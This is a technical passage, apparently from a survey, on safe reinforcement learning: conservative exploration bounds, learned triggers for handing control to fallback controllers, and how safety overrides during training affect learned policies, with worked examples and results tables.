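SPIBB copies the baseline wherever data are scarce, even if the baseline acts dangerously there. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses this by computing a shield from the same data. The shield works like the interval-based ones described earlier and blocks an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state before the target could exceed a limit.

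The program first applies the shield to the baseline and divides the probability of each blocked action equally among the allowed ones. If the shield blocks the alley at the junction, the baseline's 10% chance of taking it is split, adding 5 percentage points each to the street and the park. SPIBB then starts from this corrected baseline, so the new policy no longer has to copy the baseline's trips down the alley, and the robot always takes the park.

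The method requires knowing which states are unsafe and which outcomes are possible, but not how probable those outcomes are. Its proof also requires every state to have an action within the risk limit. If a state has no such action, the program allows the actions closest to the limit, and the proof no longer applies. Like some other shields, it checks each decision separately, so the total risk over a trip can exceed the limit. Galesloot and colleagues set the limit at 1% in one of their four tasks and at 20% in the other three, which still allows considerable risk. They built the intervals to hold with 90% confidence.

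The experiments used 1,000 trained policies for each data-set size. With little data, the shielded versions did better both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, and with plenty of data the difference mostly disappeared. In the largest task, a maze with two randomly moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded policies did better than the average unshielded policy at every data-set size. On an icy grid with holes, policies trained on small data sets did not reach the goal with or without a shield, but the shielded ones stayed out of the holes.

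These baselines left a lot of room for improvement, since half of the baseline's behaviour was random in three tasks and 95% was random in the fourth. A shield would probably improve a carefully written controller less. Shielding also changes the performance guarantee, which now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline instead of the original one. If the shield blocks a high-reward action that carried only a small risk, the new policy may collect less reward than the original baseline.

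### Keeping a floor while experimenting

A fixed log contains no data on the outcomes of actions that nobody tried. To learn about them, a system can try them during normal operation while limiting the loss in performance. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest case, in which a system repeatedly chooses among a default option and K alternatives with unknown average rewards. Such problems are called bandits, after slot machines. The paper's example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to let revenue ever fall more than 10% below that of the current one.

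If μ₀ is the default's average reward and α is the fraction of it the company can tolerate losing, the total expected reward after every round t must be at least (1 − α)μ₀t. Suppose a robot's usual route earns 0.5 per trip and α is 0.1. Each usual trip then earns 0.05 more than the floor requires. A trip on an unknown route might earn nothing, which is 0.45 below the floor, so the robot needs nine usual trips to cover one trial. With α at 0.01, it needs 99.

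Conservative UCB builds on a standard method that tries the option with the highest plausible average reward. Before each trial, it adds up cautious estimates of everything earned so far and checks that the budget would stay above zero. If it might not, the algorithm uses the default. As the data improve, the cautious estimates rise and the algorithm needs the default less often.

Engineers measure the cost of learning as regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. After n rounds, Wu and colleagues bound the regret by a constant times

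√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L is a confidence term that grows roughly with the logarithm of n. The first part is the ordinary cost of learning, and the second is the price of the floor. Halving α doubles that price, but it hardly grows with time, so a system that runs for long enough loses little per round. A simpler plan, which builds the whole budget first and experiments afterwards, multiplies the ordinary cost by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the robot example. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a worst-case cost proportional to K/(αμ₀).

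The formula shows how the extra regret from staying above the floor scales, but it does not predict the amount in a given case. In a more detailed version of the bound, the extra regret shrinks when the default is nearly as good as the best option, because each round spent on the default then loses little reward. In simulations with a default worth 0.5, one alternative worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4, Conservative UCB with α set to 0.1 eventually did nearly as well as the unrestricted method. A competing algorithm had lower regret but fell below the floor in the early rounds.

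The floor applies to expected rewards, so a run of bad luck can push actual rewards below it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead sets the floor on the rewards actually received. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) covers defaults whose choices depend on the situation, such as a company's existing strategy or a hand-written controller.

With a robot, the current action also affects later states. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that returning to the baseline may then not rebuild the budget at once. A robot that has explored its way into a distant car park with a low battery earns nothing for a while, whichever policy drives it home. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) cites a result from 2022 that puts the extra regret in this setting,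 up to constants and logarithms, at

H³SAΔ₀ / ( κ(κ + Δ₀) )

for runs of H steps with S states and A actions. Δ₀ is how far the baseline falls short of the best policy, and κ is the tolerated loss. If the baseline is already optimal, the price is zero. If κ is much smaller than Δ₀, the price is about H³SA/κ, so it doubles when κ halves, as in the bandit formula. The factor H³ makes long tasks expensive, because doubling their length multiplies the price by eight.

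A floor on the running total also permits long bad stretches. After 900 usual trips, the robot in the example has a budget of 45, enough for 100 failed deliveries in a row. The 2023 paper therefore applies the requirement to each episode separately, so good episodes cannot build up a budget for later failures.

### Limits of a floor on average return

A policy can pass every test in this section and still crash more often than the baseline. Under the corridor rover's reward, a cautious baseline that covers 20 metres in 250 steps and never crashes returns 70. A faster policy that needs 200 steps but crashes after a metre on one trip in ten averages about 97, so safe policy improvement would accept it even if no loss in return were tolerated.

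The guarantee also allows each update to fail with probability up to δ. A company that retrains every month with δ at 0.1 could have up to a 72% chance of at least one failure in a year, if failures are independent. The tolerated losses can also add up. If each new policy becomes the next baseline and ζ is 0.02, twelve updates could lower the average return by 0.24 without breaking the guarantee. Keeping the original controller as the baseline prevents this drift, but the data then come from newer policies, which the SPIBB proof does not cover.

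All of these proofs assume that the environment stays the same, except for a version of the bandit result with a weaker guarantee. A summer log might hold thousands of fast trips through the park, enough to meet any practical threshold, but none would show what happens on ice. Wienhöft and colleagues mention extensions to changing environments and to robots that sense only part of the state, but these require further assumptions about how the environment changes or what the robot can't sense.

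Finally, the baseline's own faults limit this approach. If the baseline loses one parcel in five, the guarantee is only that the new policy will probably do little worse. Without a shield, SPIBB also preserves the baseline's specific mistakes wherever data are scarce. If the hand-written controller brakes on level crossings and the log contains only a few crossings, the new policy will brake there too.

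## Deciding when to hand over without a computed safe region

Safe policy improvement determines before deployment where a new policy may depart from the old controller, whereas a monitor that switches between two policies has to decide while the system runs. A Simplex monitor uses a computed recoverable region to decide when to switch, but many systems have no model good enough to compute one. For example, there are no accurate equations for how a pile of blocks topples when a gripper brushes it, or for how fast a mobile connection will be in ten seconds.

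Engineers can instead have a program estimate a score from data and switch to the hand-written policy when the score crosses a threshold. The score may measure predicted danger, how unfamiliar the inputs are, how much several networks disagree, or how well the task seems to be going.

### Estimating danger from recorded accidents

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a network called a safety critic. It takes in the current state and the action that the learned policy proposes, and estimates

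Q(s, a) = Σₖ γᵏ · Pr(a safety violation k steps from now)

where γ is the discount factor. If the estimate exceeds a threshold ε, a recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy is also learned, and it picks actions that make the estimate as low as possible.

Together, γ and ε determine how early the switch comes. In a task where a robot had to pull a block out of a group without toppling any, one version used γ = 0.85 and ε = 0.35. With these values, a certain violation six steps ahead gives 0.85⁶ = 0.38 and triggers the switch, but one seven steps ahead gives 0.32 and doesn't. If a robot needed eight steps to avoid a violation, the switch would come too late even with a perfect critic. A 45% chance of a violation at the next step also gives 0.38, so the value can't distinguish that case from a certain violation six steps away. A higher γ gives distant violations more weight, but Thananjeyan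 and colleagues found that setting it too high marks so many states as risky that safe and unsafe ones become hard to tell apart.

The critic can learn to recognize danger only from examples of it. For the block task, the researchers supplied 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of which contained violations, though 1,000 steps were enough for good results. They produced these violations on purpose, which is easy in a simulator but expensive with a delivery robot.

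Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a surgical research robot that had to steer around obstacles using camera images. During training, the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than with the next best method in simulation, and 3 times better on the real robot. They also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. In the block task it was in control for 95% to 98% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation, perhaps because the detection came too late. A better fallback might help there. On the real robot the recovery policy was in control for none of the violations, which means that the critic failed to detect the danger every time, and a better fallback can't help with that.

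The same kind of trigger can activate a hand-written fallback. Thananjeyan and colleagues cite work by Richter and Roy in which a learned estimate of collision risk activates a hand-designed safety controller.

### What moving the threshold does

Suppose engineers collect 1,000 moments from a delivery robot's trips, and in 20 of them the learned policy would have hit something. A critic gives each moment a danger score between 0 and 1. The results might look like this:

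| Hand over above | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Share of interventions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19 | 1 | 196 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 67% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the critic miss more dangers. No threshold eliminates both errors, because some safe moments score higher than some dangerous ones, and only a better critic can change that. Because danger is rare, most interventions are unnecessary even at a threshold of 0.5, where the critic wrongly flags only 5% of safe moments. The best threshold depends on how bad a collision is compared with a needless stop.

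### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreeing networks

Video streaming is convenient for comparing triggers because mistakes do little harm. A player downloads a few seconds of video at a time and chooses the quality of each piece. If the quality is too high for the connection, the stored video (the buffer) runs out and playback stalls. Pensieve is a learned policy for choosing the quality, while Buffer-Based is a hand-written rule that bases the choice mainly on how much video is stored.

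Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested three ways to decide when Pensieve should give way to Buffer-Based:

- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A program learns a boundary around most of the training data. Its input is the average and spread of recent download speeds over several steps. It switches when three inputs in a row fall outside the boundary.
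- **Disagreement among policies.** Five copies of Pensieve start training from different random parameters. The program discards the two most unusual outputs and measures how much the remaining three differ in their choice of action.
- **Disagreement among value estimates.** Five networks predict the future reward of a single policy, and the program compares their predictions in the same way.

The two disagreement triggers switch when the measured disagreement varies by more than a set amount over five steps, several times in a row. Taken literally, this rule would not cause a switch when the networks' disagreement is large but steady.

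Waiting for several alarms prevents many needless switches. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, independently of each other, and the video has 240 pieces, as in these tests. A false switch is almost certain if one flag is enough, but the chance falls to about 3% if it takes three in a row. In practice the reduction is smaller, because successive inputs overlap and errors come in clusters. Waiting also delays real switches. A detector that flags real trouble 80% of the time has only a 51% chance of flagging it in all of the first three steps.

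The researchers used two sets of recorded mobile connections and four sets of artificial ones, and set the thresholds so that all three triggers performed equally well on connections like those in training. On such connections, Pensieve always beat Buffer-Based, and the versions with a trigger performed between the two, so false alarms reduced their performance somewhat. On the 30 combinations in which the training and test connections differed, Pensieve usually lost to Buffer-Based, and sometimes to random choices.

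All three triggers improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results on unfamiliar connections. Detecting unfamiliar inputs raised the average and the worst result most. Disagreement among value estimates gave the best single result, perhaps because it let Pensieve continue on new connections it could handle. Disagreement among policies did worst, with an average below that of random choices. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies had learned different but equally good policies. If so, they would disagree even on familiar connections, and the threshold would have to be so lenient that it missed cases where Pensieve should have handed over.

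Each signal has its own limitations. An unfamiliar input may be harmless, and the policy may handle a familiar one badly. A detector that receives only download speeds can't detect a change in anything else. Networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer, and measuring their disagreement won't reveal the error.

### Newer triggers for video streaming

Simple rules still have an advantage on unfamiliar connections. *NSMA* (2026) tested policies on three networks that were new to them and had almost unpredictable speeds. Hand-written rules did best, while Pensieve and two other learned policies fell far behind. The paper's own learned policy, which has a hand-written rule built into its training, came close to the rules.

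A monitor can check each choice the learned policy makes, rather than whether the whole situation is unfamiliar. *SafeSABR* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for video streamed over Starlink, where download speeds can collapse as the connection moves between satellites. The monitor uses a cautious estimate of the download speed from a learned forecast. It allows the chosen quality level only if the download should finish with some time to spare before the buffered video runs out. Otherwise it drops to the highest level that passes, or to the lowest level if none does.

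For example, four seconds of video at 60 megabits per second is 240 megabits. If the forecast is 30 megabits per second, the download should take 8 seconds. A player with 10 seconds of video stored and a 1-second margin would allow the download. But if the true speed is 20 megabits per second, the download takes 12 seconds and playback stalls for 2 seconds.

On real Starlink recordings, combining the monitor with training that penalises long stalls reduced the share of sessions with more than 10 seconds of stalling from 22.8% to 7.2%, but lowered the overall quality score by 1.8%. The monitor changed only 4.3% of choices in this full system. Adding only the monitor to a policy trained by imitation reduced severe stalls from 28.7% to 9.7% and lowered the quality score by 1.7%.

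The forecast was a poor basis for a guarantee because it was too high in 69% of cases when the connection was slow. The monitor still helped because an overestimate does no harm if enough video is stored or the next piece is small. RobustMPC, a hand-written planner, had severe stalls in only 3.8% of sessions, and its quality score was about 1.4% below SafeSABR's. Anyone who mainly wants to avoid stalls might therefore prefer the hand-written planner on its own.

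Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, derive a trigger from the learned policy's failures. Their program, REGUARD, searches for network conditions in which the learned policy does much worse than the best of several hand-written policies, which excludes conditions that are hopeless for every policy. It then compares the actions of the learned policy with those of the best hand-written one and writes short threshold rules that recognise risky states and push the action in the direction that worked. In all other states the learned policy runs unchanged.

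For Pensieve and two other learned network controllers, the search found conditions in which they lost 43% to 64% of the achievable performance. The first set of rules closed 79% to 85% of the gap. A person can read these rules, which is an advantage over a neural critic, but they cover only the kinds of failure that the search found. The true worst case is at least as bad as the worst example found, and may be worse.

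The trigger for handing over doesn't always have to be learned. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022) uses a simple rule to pick video quality during training whenever the amount of stored video is below a hand-set limit. This works because a single number is enough to detect danger in streaming, which is seldom true for a robot on a pavement.

### CALF-Wrapper: switching on signs of progress

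*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) uses a value estimate while keeping a formal guarantee. Its CALF-Wrapper combines a trained policy, that policy's critic, and a fallback known to reach a goal. The critic estimates future reward rather than danger.

The program remembers a record value v†, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. At each step t it does the following:

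1. If the system is already in the goal region, the fallback acts.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's estimate for the current state is at least v† + ν, the learned policy acts and the estimate becomes the new record. The margin ν is a positive number that engineers choose.
3. If the estimate is lower than that, the learned policy still acts with probability p·λᵗ, where p is between 0 and 1 and λ is below 1.
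4. In all remaining cases, the fallback acts.

The third step gives the learned policy another chance when the critic fails to detect real progress. With p = 1 and λ = 0.95, the probability of giving it that chance is 60% after 10 steps and 0.6% after 100.

If the fallback makes the distance to the goal region shrink to zero with probability at least 1 − ε from every starting state, the combined system is guaranteed to do so with at least the same probability. The proof depends on the learned policy acting only a finite number of times. Each new record must exceed the last by at least ν, and the program caps the critic's estimates, so the number of records is finite. The number of random uses is also finite, because its expected value is at most p/(1 − λ), which is 20 in this example. After the last use, the fallback acts alone, and it can reach the goal from whatever state the system is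 in.

The critic doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. A bad critic may waste time or reward, but it can't keep setting new records forever below a fixed cap. The system still reached the goal in every trial when the researchers added random noise to the critic's estimates. Even with noise 200 times as large as ν, the main effect was a lower return on two of the four tasks, close to the fallback's return on its own.

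But the guarantee sets no useful deadline. In the pendulum task, ν was 0.0155 and the cap was 0. If the critic's first estimate were −100, the estimate could set about 6,450 new records before reaching the cap. A trial lasts only 200 steps, so the guarantee doesn't rule out the learned policy acting for the whole trial. Malaniya and colleagues also prove bounds on the time to reach and stay near the goal, but these need further assumptions about the fallback and the critic.

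#### Results on four simulated tasks

The tasks were to balance a pendulum upright, swing up a pole on a cart, steer an underwater vehicle to an opening at the surface, and drive a robot to a goal, optionally catching a moving treasure on the way. The researchers tried six settings, which differed in how quickly the chance of using the learned policy anyway declined. For each setting, they ran 100 trials per task with each of three versions of the learned policy, taken from different levels of performance during training.

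With well-trained learned policies, 23 of the 24 combinations of task and setting earned a significantly higher return than the fallback, and nine beat both the fallback and the learned policy. With poorly trained learned policies, only one combination beat the fallback, 15 did worse, and eight showed no significant difference. The table gives the average pendulum results, where returns closer to zero are better. The percentages in the first column are the minimum average share of steps that the random rule would give the learned policy if the fallback did not take over in the goal region.

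| Pendulum | Return, well-trained | At goal at the end | Return, poorly trained | At goal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −373 | 100% | −373 | 100% |
| Learned policy alone | −341 | 77% | −1,096 | 0% |
| Conservative (0%) | −215 | 100% | −372 | 100% |
| Guarded (10%) | −203 | 100% | −376 | 100% |
| Moderate (35%) | −215 | 100% | −527 | 99% |
| Balanced (50%) | −220 | 100% | −675 | 72% |
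| High (70%) | −274 | 92% | −889 | 12% |
| Almost Open (95%) | −306 | 84% | −1,051 | 2% |

With the well-trained policy, the Guarded setting did better than either the learned policy or the fallback alone, although the fallback supplied 85% of the actions. Presumably the learned policy was better at swinging the pendulum up and the fallback at keeping it upright. With the poorly trained policy, the Conservative setting used the fallback for 99.5% of actions and did about as well as the fallback alone. The system did worse as it used the poorly trained policy more freely.

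The Conservative and Guarded settings ended every trial of every task at the goal. The more permissive settings often ran out of time, even with a good policy. On the treasure task, the High setting with a well-trained policy earned an average return of 34, compared with −30 for the fallback, but ended only 6% of trials at the goal. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers what happens eventually, but it would matter for tasks with a deadline.

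Reaching the goal also doesn't guarantee safe behavior on the way. The underwater vehicle was supposed to avoid a contaminated zone. With a poorly trained policy in the Guarded setting, it reached the surface opening every time, but its average return was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback, so it probably spent much more time in the contaminated zone. Malaniya and colleagues state that CALF-Wrapper doesn't detect or prevent violations, and that the results shouldn't be read as evidence of collision avoidance.

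A fallback that can only brake never reaches a goal, so a delivery robot would need a slow controller that can find its way to the door from anywhere. All the tests were simulations, and it is much harder to establish whether such a controller exists for a busy pavement than to work out how to switch to it.

### The risk of switching too often

A noisy trigger can make a system alternate rapidly between two controllers, which can be dangerous even if each is stable on its own. Suppose a system has two state variables. At every step, controller A halves both and then adds twice the second variable's previous value to the first. Controller B does the same with the two variables swapped. Either controller alone eventually brings both variables to zero. If they alternate at every step, the variables grow about 4.5-fold every two steps. If each stays in control for five steps at a time, the variables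 shrink by about 60% every ten steps.

A minimum time in control, called a dwell time, prevents this problem, but calculating it normally requires a model. Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, estimate it while the system runs. They study systems with several modes, each of which follows

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + noise

where x is the state, u is the action, and the matrices A and B are different in each mode and unknown at the start. The cost at each step is a known quadratic function of x and u. Something outside the controller, such as a doctor choosing the next treatment, determines the order of the modes and reveals only the next one. The algorithm decides when to make the switch and how to control the system until then. From one switch to the next, the expected squared size of the state must fall to a set fraction of its previous value, plus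 an allowance for noise.

The researchers measure regret, here the extra cost compared with a controller that knows A and B for every mode and also learns the order one mode at a time. Up to constants and logarithms, the expected regret is at most

M^(1/4) · n^(3/4) + m

where M is the number of modes, n the number of switches, and m the number of "malignant" switches, which tend to make later switches more expensive. The first part grows more slowly than the number of switches, so the cost of learning per switch falls. It halves when there are 16 times as many switches. The second part doesn't fall in this way if a fixed share of switches are malignant.

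Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues show that a system can learn how long to wait between switches with a limited loss of performance, which is a reason to add a dwell time to a learned trigger. They don't show how to make that trigger reliable. The order of modes is set externally, so their method doesn't detect when a learned policy has become dangerous. Their result also covers only linear systems, and it limits the average size of the state, which doesn't rule out a single collision.

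### How much of the guarantee survives

The Simplex proof requires the monitor to reject every action that could take the system out of the recoverable region. Engineers can usually only estimate how often a learned trigger misses such an action. If a trigger catches all 300 dangerous situations in a test, its true miss rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A fleet of delivery robots that meets 1,000 such situations a year could still average up to about ten misses a year.

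That estimate is also reliable only if the test situations are representative, which is doubtful when the robot meets something new. It may also stop being accurate after the learned policy is retrained. The critic in Recovery RL estimates danger for the current combination of policies, and a new learned policy may reach states that the old one never did. Engineers would have to test the trigger again after each change, so they would lose the freedom to replace the learned policy that Simplex gives them.

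CALF-Wrapper keeps its full guarantee even when its trigger is wrong, because it limits how often the learned policy can act and the fallback can make up for earlier mistakes on the way to a goal. No fallback can undo a collision, so the same approach can't guarantee that a system never hits anything. For that, engineers still need a check with a proof behind it, even if it covers only braking distance. They can add a learned trigger to hand over earlier, but the safety guarantee still comes from the check.

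## What safety overrides do to training and to measured performance

Engineers can add a safety override, such as a shield, filter or Simplex monitor, after a policy has finished training or while it is still learning. A policy trained without one makes mistakes, usually in a simulator, and learns from the penalties. An override that runs during training prevents those mistakes, which is necessary if a robot learns on a real pavement, but it also changes what the policy can learn.

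### What a policy learns when an override corrects it

Suppose a delivery robot is so close to a wall that braking is its only safe action. If the policy brakes, the robot loses time and the reward is −1. If the policy proposes to accelerate, the override brakes instead, and the reward is again −1. Because the rewards are equal, training doesn't teach the policy to prefer braking. Without the override, accelerating would have caused a collision and a reward of perhaps −100, and the policy would soon have stopped proposing it.

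Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a change to the environment in which the policy learns. If the override always picks the same replacement ψ(s) in state s, the reward for proposing action a becomes

r(s, a) if a is safe, and r(s, ψ(s)) if it is not

When a safety override replaces an unsafe action, the next state depends on the replacement. All unsafe actions in a state therefore have the same result, so the policy can't learn that one is a slight mistake and another a disaster. If the replacement happens to be good for the task, training may even favour unsafe proposals because they trigger it. The policy then depends on the override, and if the override fails or someone switches it off, the policy faces dangers it has never experienced.

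Adding an override after training avoids this problem. But because the policy was never overridden during training, it may keep proposing the action that the override has just rejected.

### What to record after an intervention

Reinforcement learning updates a policy from records of states, actions, rewards and next states. After an intervention, engineers have to decide which action and reward to record. Krasowski and colleagues compare four options, shown here for the robot at the wall with a penalty of 0.5 per intervention:

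| Option | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Accelerate | −1 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | Accelerate | −1.5 |
| Executed action | Brake | −1 |
| Both | Accelerate, and separately brake | −1.5 and −1 |

The penalty for interventions encourages the policy to brake by itself. SAILR, which Wagener, Boots and Cheng proposed in 2021, also penalises interventions, aiming to produce a policy that no longer needs them.

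Recording the executed action accurately shows what braking does, but it doesn't suit every training algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, learn from actions that the current policy chose, but an override may take an action that the policy would almost never choose. Off-policy algorithms, such as SAC and TD3, can learn from actions chosen in any way.

If engineers have a model that can simulate the rejected action, they can also record the predicted result, as Phan and colleagues do in their Simplex design.

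### Dependence in 880 trained agents

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) conducted the most detailed study of these choices, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents (each a learned policy together with its training algorithm) using PPO and SAC, with ten random seeds for each arrangement. They then tested each agent 100 times with the override on and 100 times with it off.

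One task was to keep a pendulum upright. The other two were to dock one spacecraft with another, first in two dimensions and then in three. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres away and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. On the way, its speed limit fell as it got closer.

The four overrides combined two ways of intervening with two ways of checking. A switch handed control to a fallback, as in Simplex, while a filter made the smallest correction it could. Either could check the state against a predefined safe region or simulate what the fallback would do. The pendulum had only the switch that simulated the fallback.

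There were five training configurations, two of which had no override during training:

- no override and no safety penalty
- no override, with a penalty for breaking the safety rule
- an override, with no penalty
- an override, with a penalty
- an override, with the executed action recorded in place of the proposed one

The table shows how often PPO agents docked in the two-dimensional task. The first figure in each cell is with the override on and the second with it off.

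| Override | Trained with a penalty only | Trained with an override only | Trained with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, predefined region | 67% / 68% | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% |
| Switch, simulated fallback | 91% / 93% | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% |
| Filter, predefined region | 68% / 69% | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% |
| Filter, simulated fallback | 78% / 76% | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% |

Agents trained with a filter and no penalty had the highest success rates when the filter was on and the lowest when it was off. Penalties reduced this dependence on the filter but did not remove it. On the pendulum, PPO agents trained with the override scored about 988 out of 1,000 whether the override was on or off. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with an override always carries a risk of dependence, and that the random seed partly determines whether it develops.

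Success rates understate the problem, because a spacecraft can break the speed limit and still dock. Agents trained with the predefined-region switch and no penalty docked 83% of the time with the switch off, but averaged 155 violations per run. Agents trained with only a penalty averaged about one. Of the agents trained with both an override and a penalty, only those with the predefined-region switch did as well, while the other three groups averaged about 150.

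The size of the penalties may explain this. The penalty was 0.001 for an intervention and at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit, so an agent that the override always kept below the limit received only the smaller penalty. The predefined-region switch seems to have been less strict. With it on, agents trained without an intervention penalty still averaged a return of −22.5, and only the speeding penalty could make the return that low. Agents trained with this switch and an intervention penalty therefore probably received the speeding penalty too. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to future work.

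#### Which methods helped

PPO agents failed badly when training recorded the executed action. In the two-dimensional docking task with the predefined-region switch, none of them docked, even with the switch on. On the pendulum, they scored 851 with the override and 307 without it. Without the override, the pendulum left the permitted range after an average of 65 of 200 steps. SAC agents trained in the same way scored about 985 with or without the override.

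Training with a penalty and no override was among the best options in all the experiments. If the agent must stay safe during training, Hamilton and colleagues recommend an override with a penalty, preferably the predefined-region switch. They suggest that a switch leaves the agent more room to explore because it intervenes only at the last moment, while a filter corrects the agent earlier.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence. All four groups in the "penalty only" column apparently had the same training, since the override was not used in it, yet their success rates without an override ranged from 68% to 93%. So the switch with a penalty may be no better than a penalty alone. The large drops in success without the override are more convincing because they compare the same agents with and without it.

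Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that PPO benefits more than SAC from training with an override. But SAC agents docked in at most 6% of the two-dimensional tests under any arrangement, and the reward had been designed for PPO, so the docking results are weak evidence about SAC in general.

In the same tests, adding an override after training could raise or lower the docking rate. PPO agents trained with neither a penalty nor an override docked 27% of the time without an override and 73% with the simulating switch. In three dimensions, agents trained with a penalty docked 80% of the time without an override but only 3% with the simulating filter, which intervened at every step.

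### How an unfair comparison can favour an override

Hamilton and colleagues began their study after trying to reproduce earlier work on safe reinforcement learning from its original code. They found that almost all the claimed advantages disappeared once they made the comparisons fair. They don't name the papers or give figures, so readers can't tell how widespread the problem was.

The paper describes three ways in which comparisons had favoured the safe method. Some studies gave only the safe agents easier starting positions. Some let the simulation continue after an unprotected agent had crashed, so that agent also had to learn to recover from situations no real vehicle could survive. Others tuned the safe method's training settings but left the ordinary method's at their defaults. Many studies also reported a single random seed, which makes it easy to pick a lucky run.

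#### A 2026 study in which removing the override made things worse

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear benefit from training with an override. Its policy chooses an action and how long to hold it before the next control update. Longer intervals reduce the need for sensing, computing and communication, but leave fewer chances to correct errors. If the predicted next state is outside the safety limit, a hand-written controller takes over and uses the shortest interval. Each intervention subtracts 100 points from the policy's reward.

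The researchers also trained policies with neither the override nor its penalty, using three random seeds per system. The table gives the average interval between updates.

| Simulated system | With override and penalty | With neither | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 1.45 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 1.84 |
| Drone in two dimensions | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 1.27 |

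Without the override, the cart and the drone also strayed much further from their target positions. Haroon and colleagues argue that the override restricts training to a region where the policy can learn to use long intervals.

This experiment measures update intervals rather than return, and it doesn't separate the effect of the override from that of the penalty. Another of their tests partly separates the two by replacing the override with an adjustable penalty based on the same safety prediction. The intervals were then 21% to 52% shorter than with the full method, and the drone violated the safety limit up to 35% of the time. A penalty alone was therefore not enough on these three systems.

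The advantage disappeared on a more complex drone with 12 state variables, trained with SAC. The average interval was 0.302 seconds with the override, 0.310 without it and about 0.31 with only the adjustable penalty. Using only the penalty caused no violations. The override still improved stability, since the drone tilted about twice as much without it.

The study's PPO results also conflict with those of Hamilton and colleagues. On the pendulum, PPO reached an interval of only about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 for DQN, an off-policy algorithm. Haroon and colleagues suggest that off-policy algorithms learn better from rare, large penalties because they can reuse old records. The intervention penalty was 100 in one study and 0.001 in the other, so the conflict may have more to do with the reward than with the override.

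### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

Krasowski and colleagues tested three ways to keep a policy's actions safe. Replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one, projection substitutes the closest safe action, and masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions. They used the same safe region for all three and ran each with five training algorithms and ten random seeds.

The harder of the two tasks was to keep a simulated drone hovering despite a disturbance. The table shows average rewards after training for two of the algorithms, when training recorded the proposed action and applied no penalty. Values closer to zero are better. For replacement and projection, the brackets give the share of steps with an intervention.

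| Algorithm | No override | Random safe replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |

With SAC, the reward improved from −0.88 without an override to −0.15 with replacement and −0.20 with projection. The unprotected policies had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96, while all the protected ones had zero. The override greatly raised the reward for these three algorithms. Staying in the safe region and hovering near the target are almost the same task here, so safety and performance hardly conflict.

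But the unprotected policies learned from the task reward alone, with no extra penalty for leaving the safe region, so the experiment doesn't show that an override beats a well-designed penalty, which was the strongest alternative in Hamilton and colleagues' study.

Replacement did best on average across all five algorithms. Surprisingly, a random safe action can work better than the safe action closest to the policy's choice, which is what projection uses. One reason may be that projection tends to put the drone at the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions remain at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues saw this happen after the policy proposed several unsafe actions in a row. Projection can also fail because of small numerical errors, so it needs its own fallback.

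Penalizing interventions gave the best average results with both replacement and projection. With PPO and replacement, the penalty raised the reward from −0.39 to −0.28 and reduced interventions from 23% to 10% of steps. With TD3 and replacement, it made the results slightly worse.

Recording the executed action did badly with PPO, as it did in Hamilton and colleagues' study. With replacement, PPO's reward was −0.43 and the override intervened on 86% of steps, compared with −0.18 and 7% for TD3. Two studies with different tasks therefore suggest avoiding this option with PPO, although it can work well with off-policy algorithms.

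### Recovering performance lost to a crude fallback

The choice of replacement action matters more when the fallback's action conflicts with the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced model predictive shielding, in which a monitor checks each proposed action by simulating whether the fallback could still make the system safe afterwards. A fallback that only brakes keeps a robot from hitting an obstacle but doesn't help the robot get around it.

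Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure the loss as recovery regret. In each state where the fallback acts, this is

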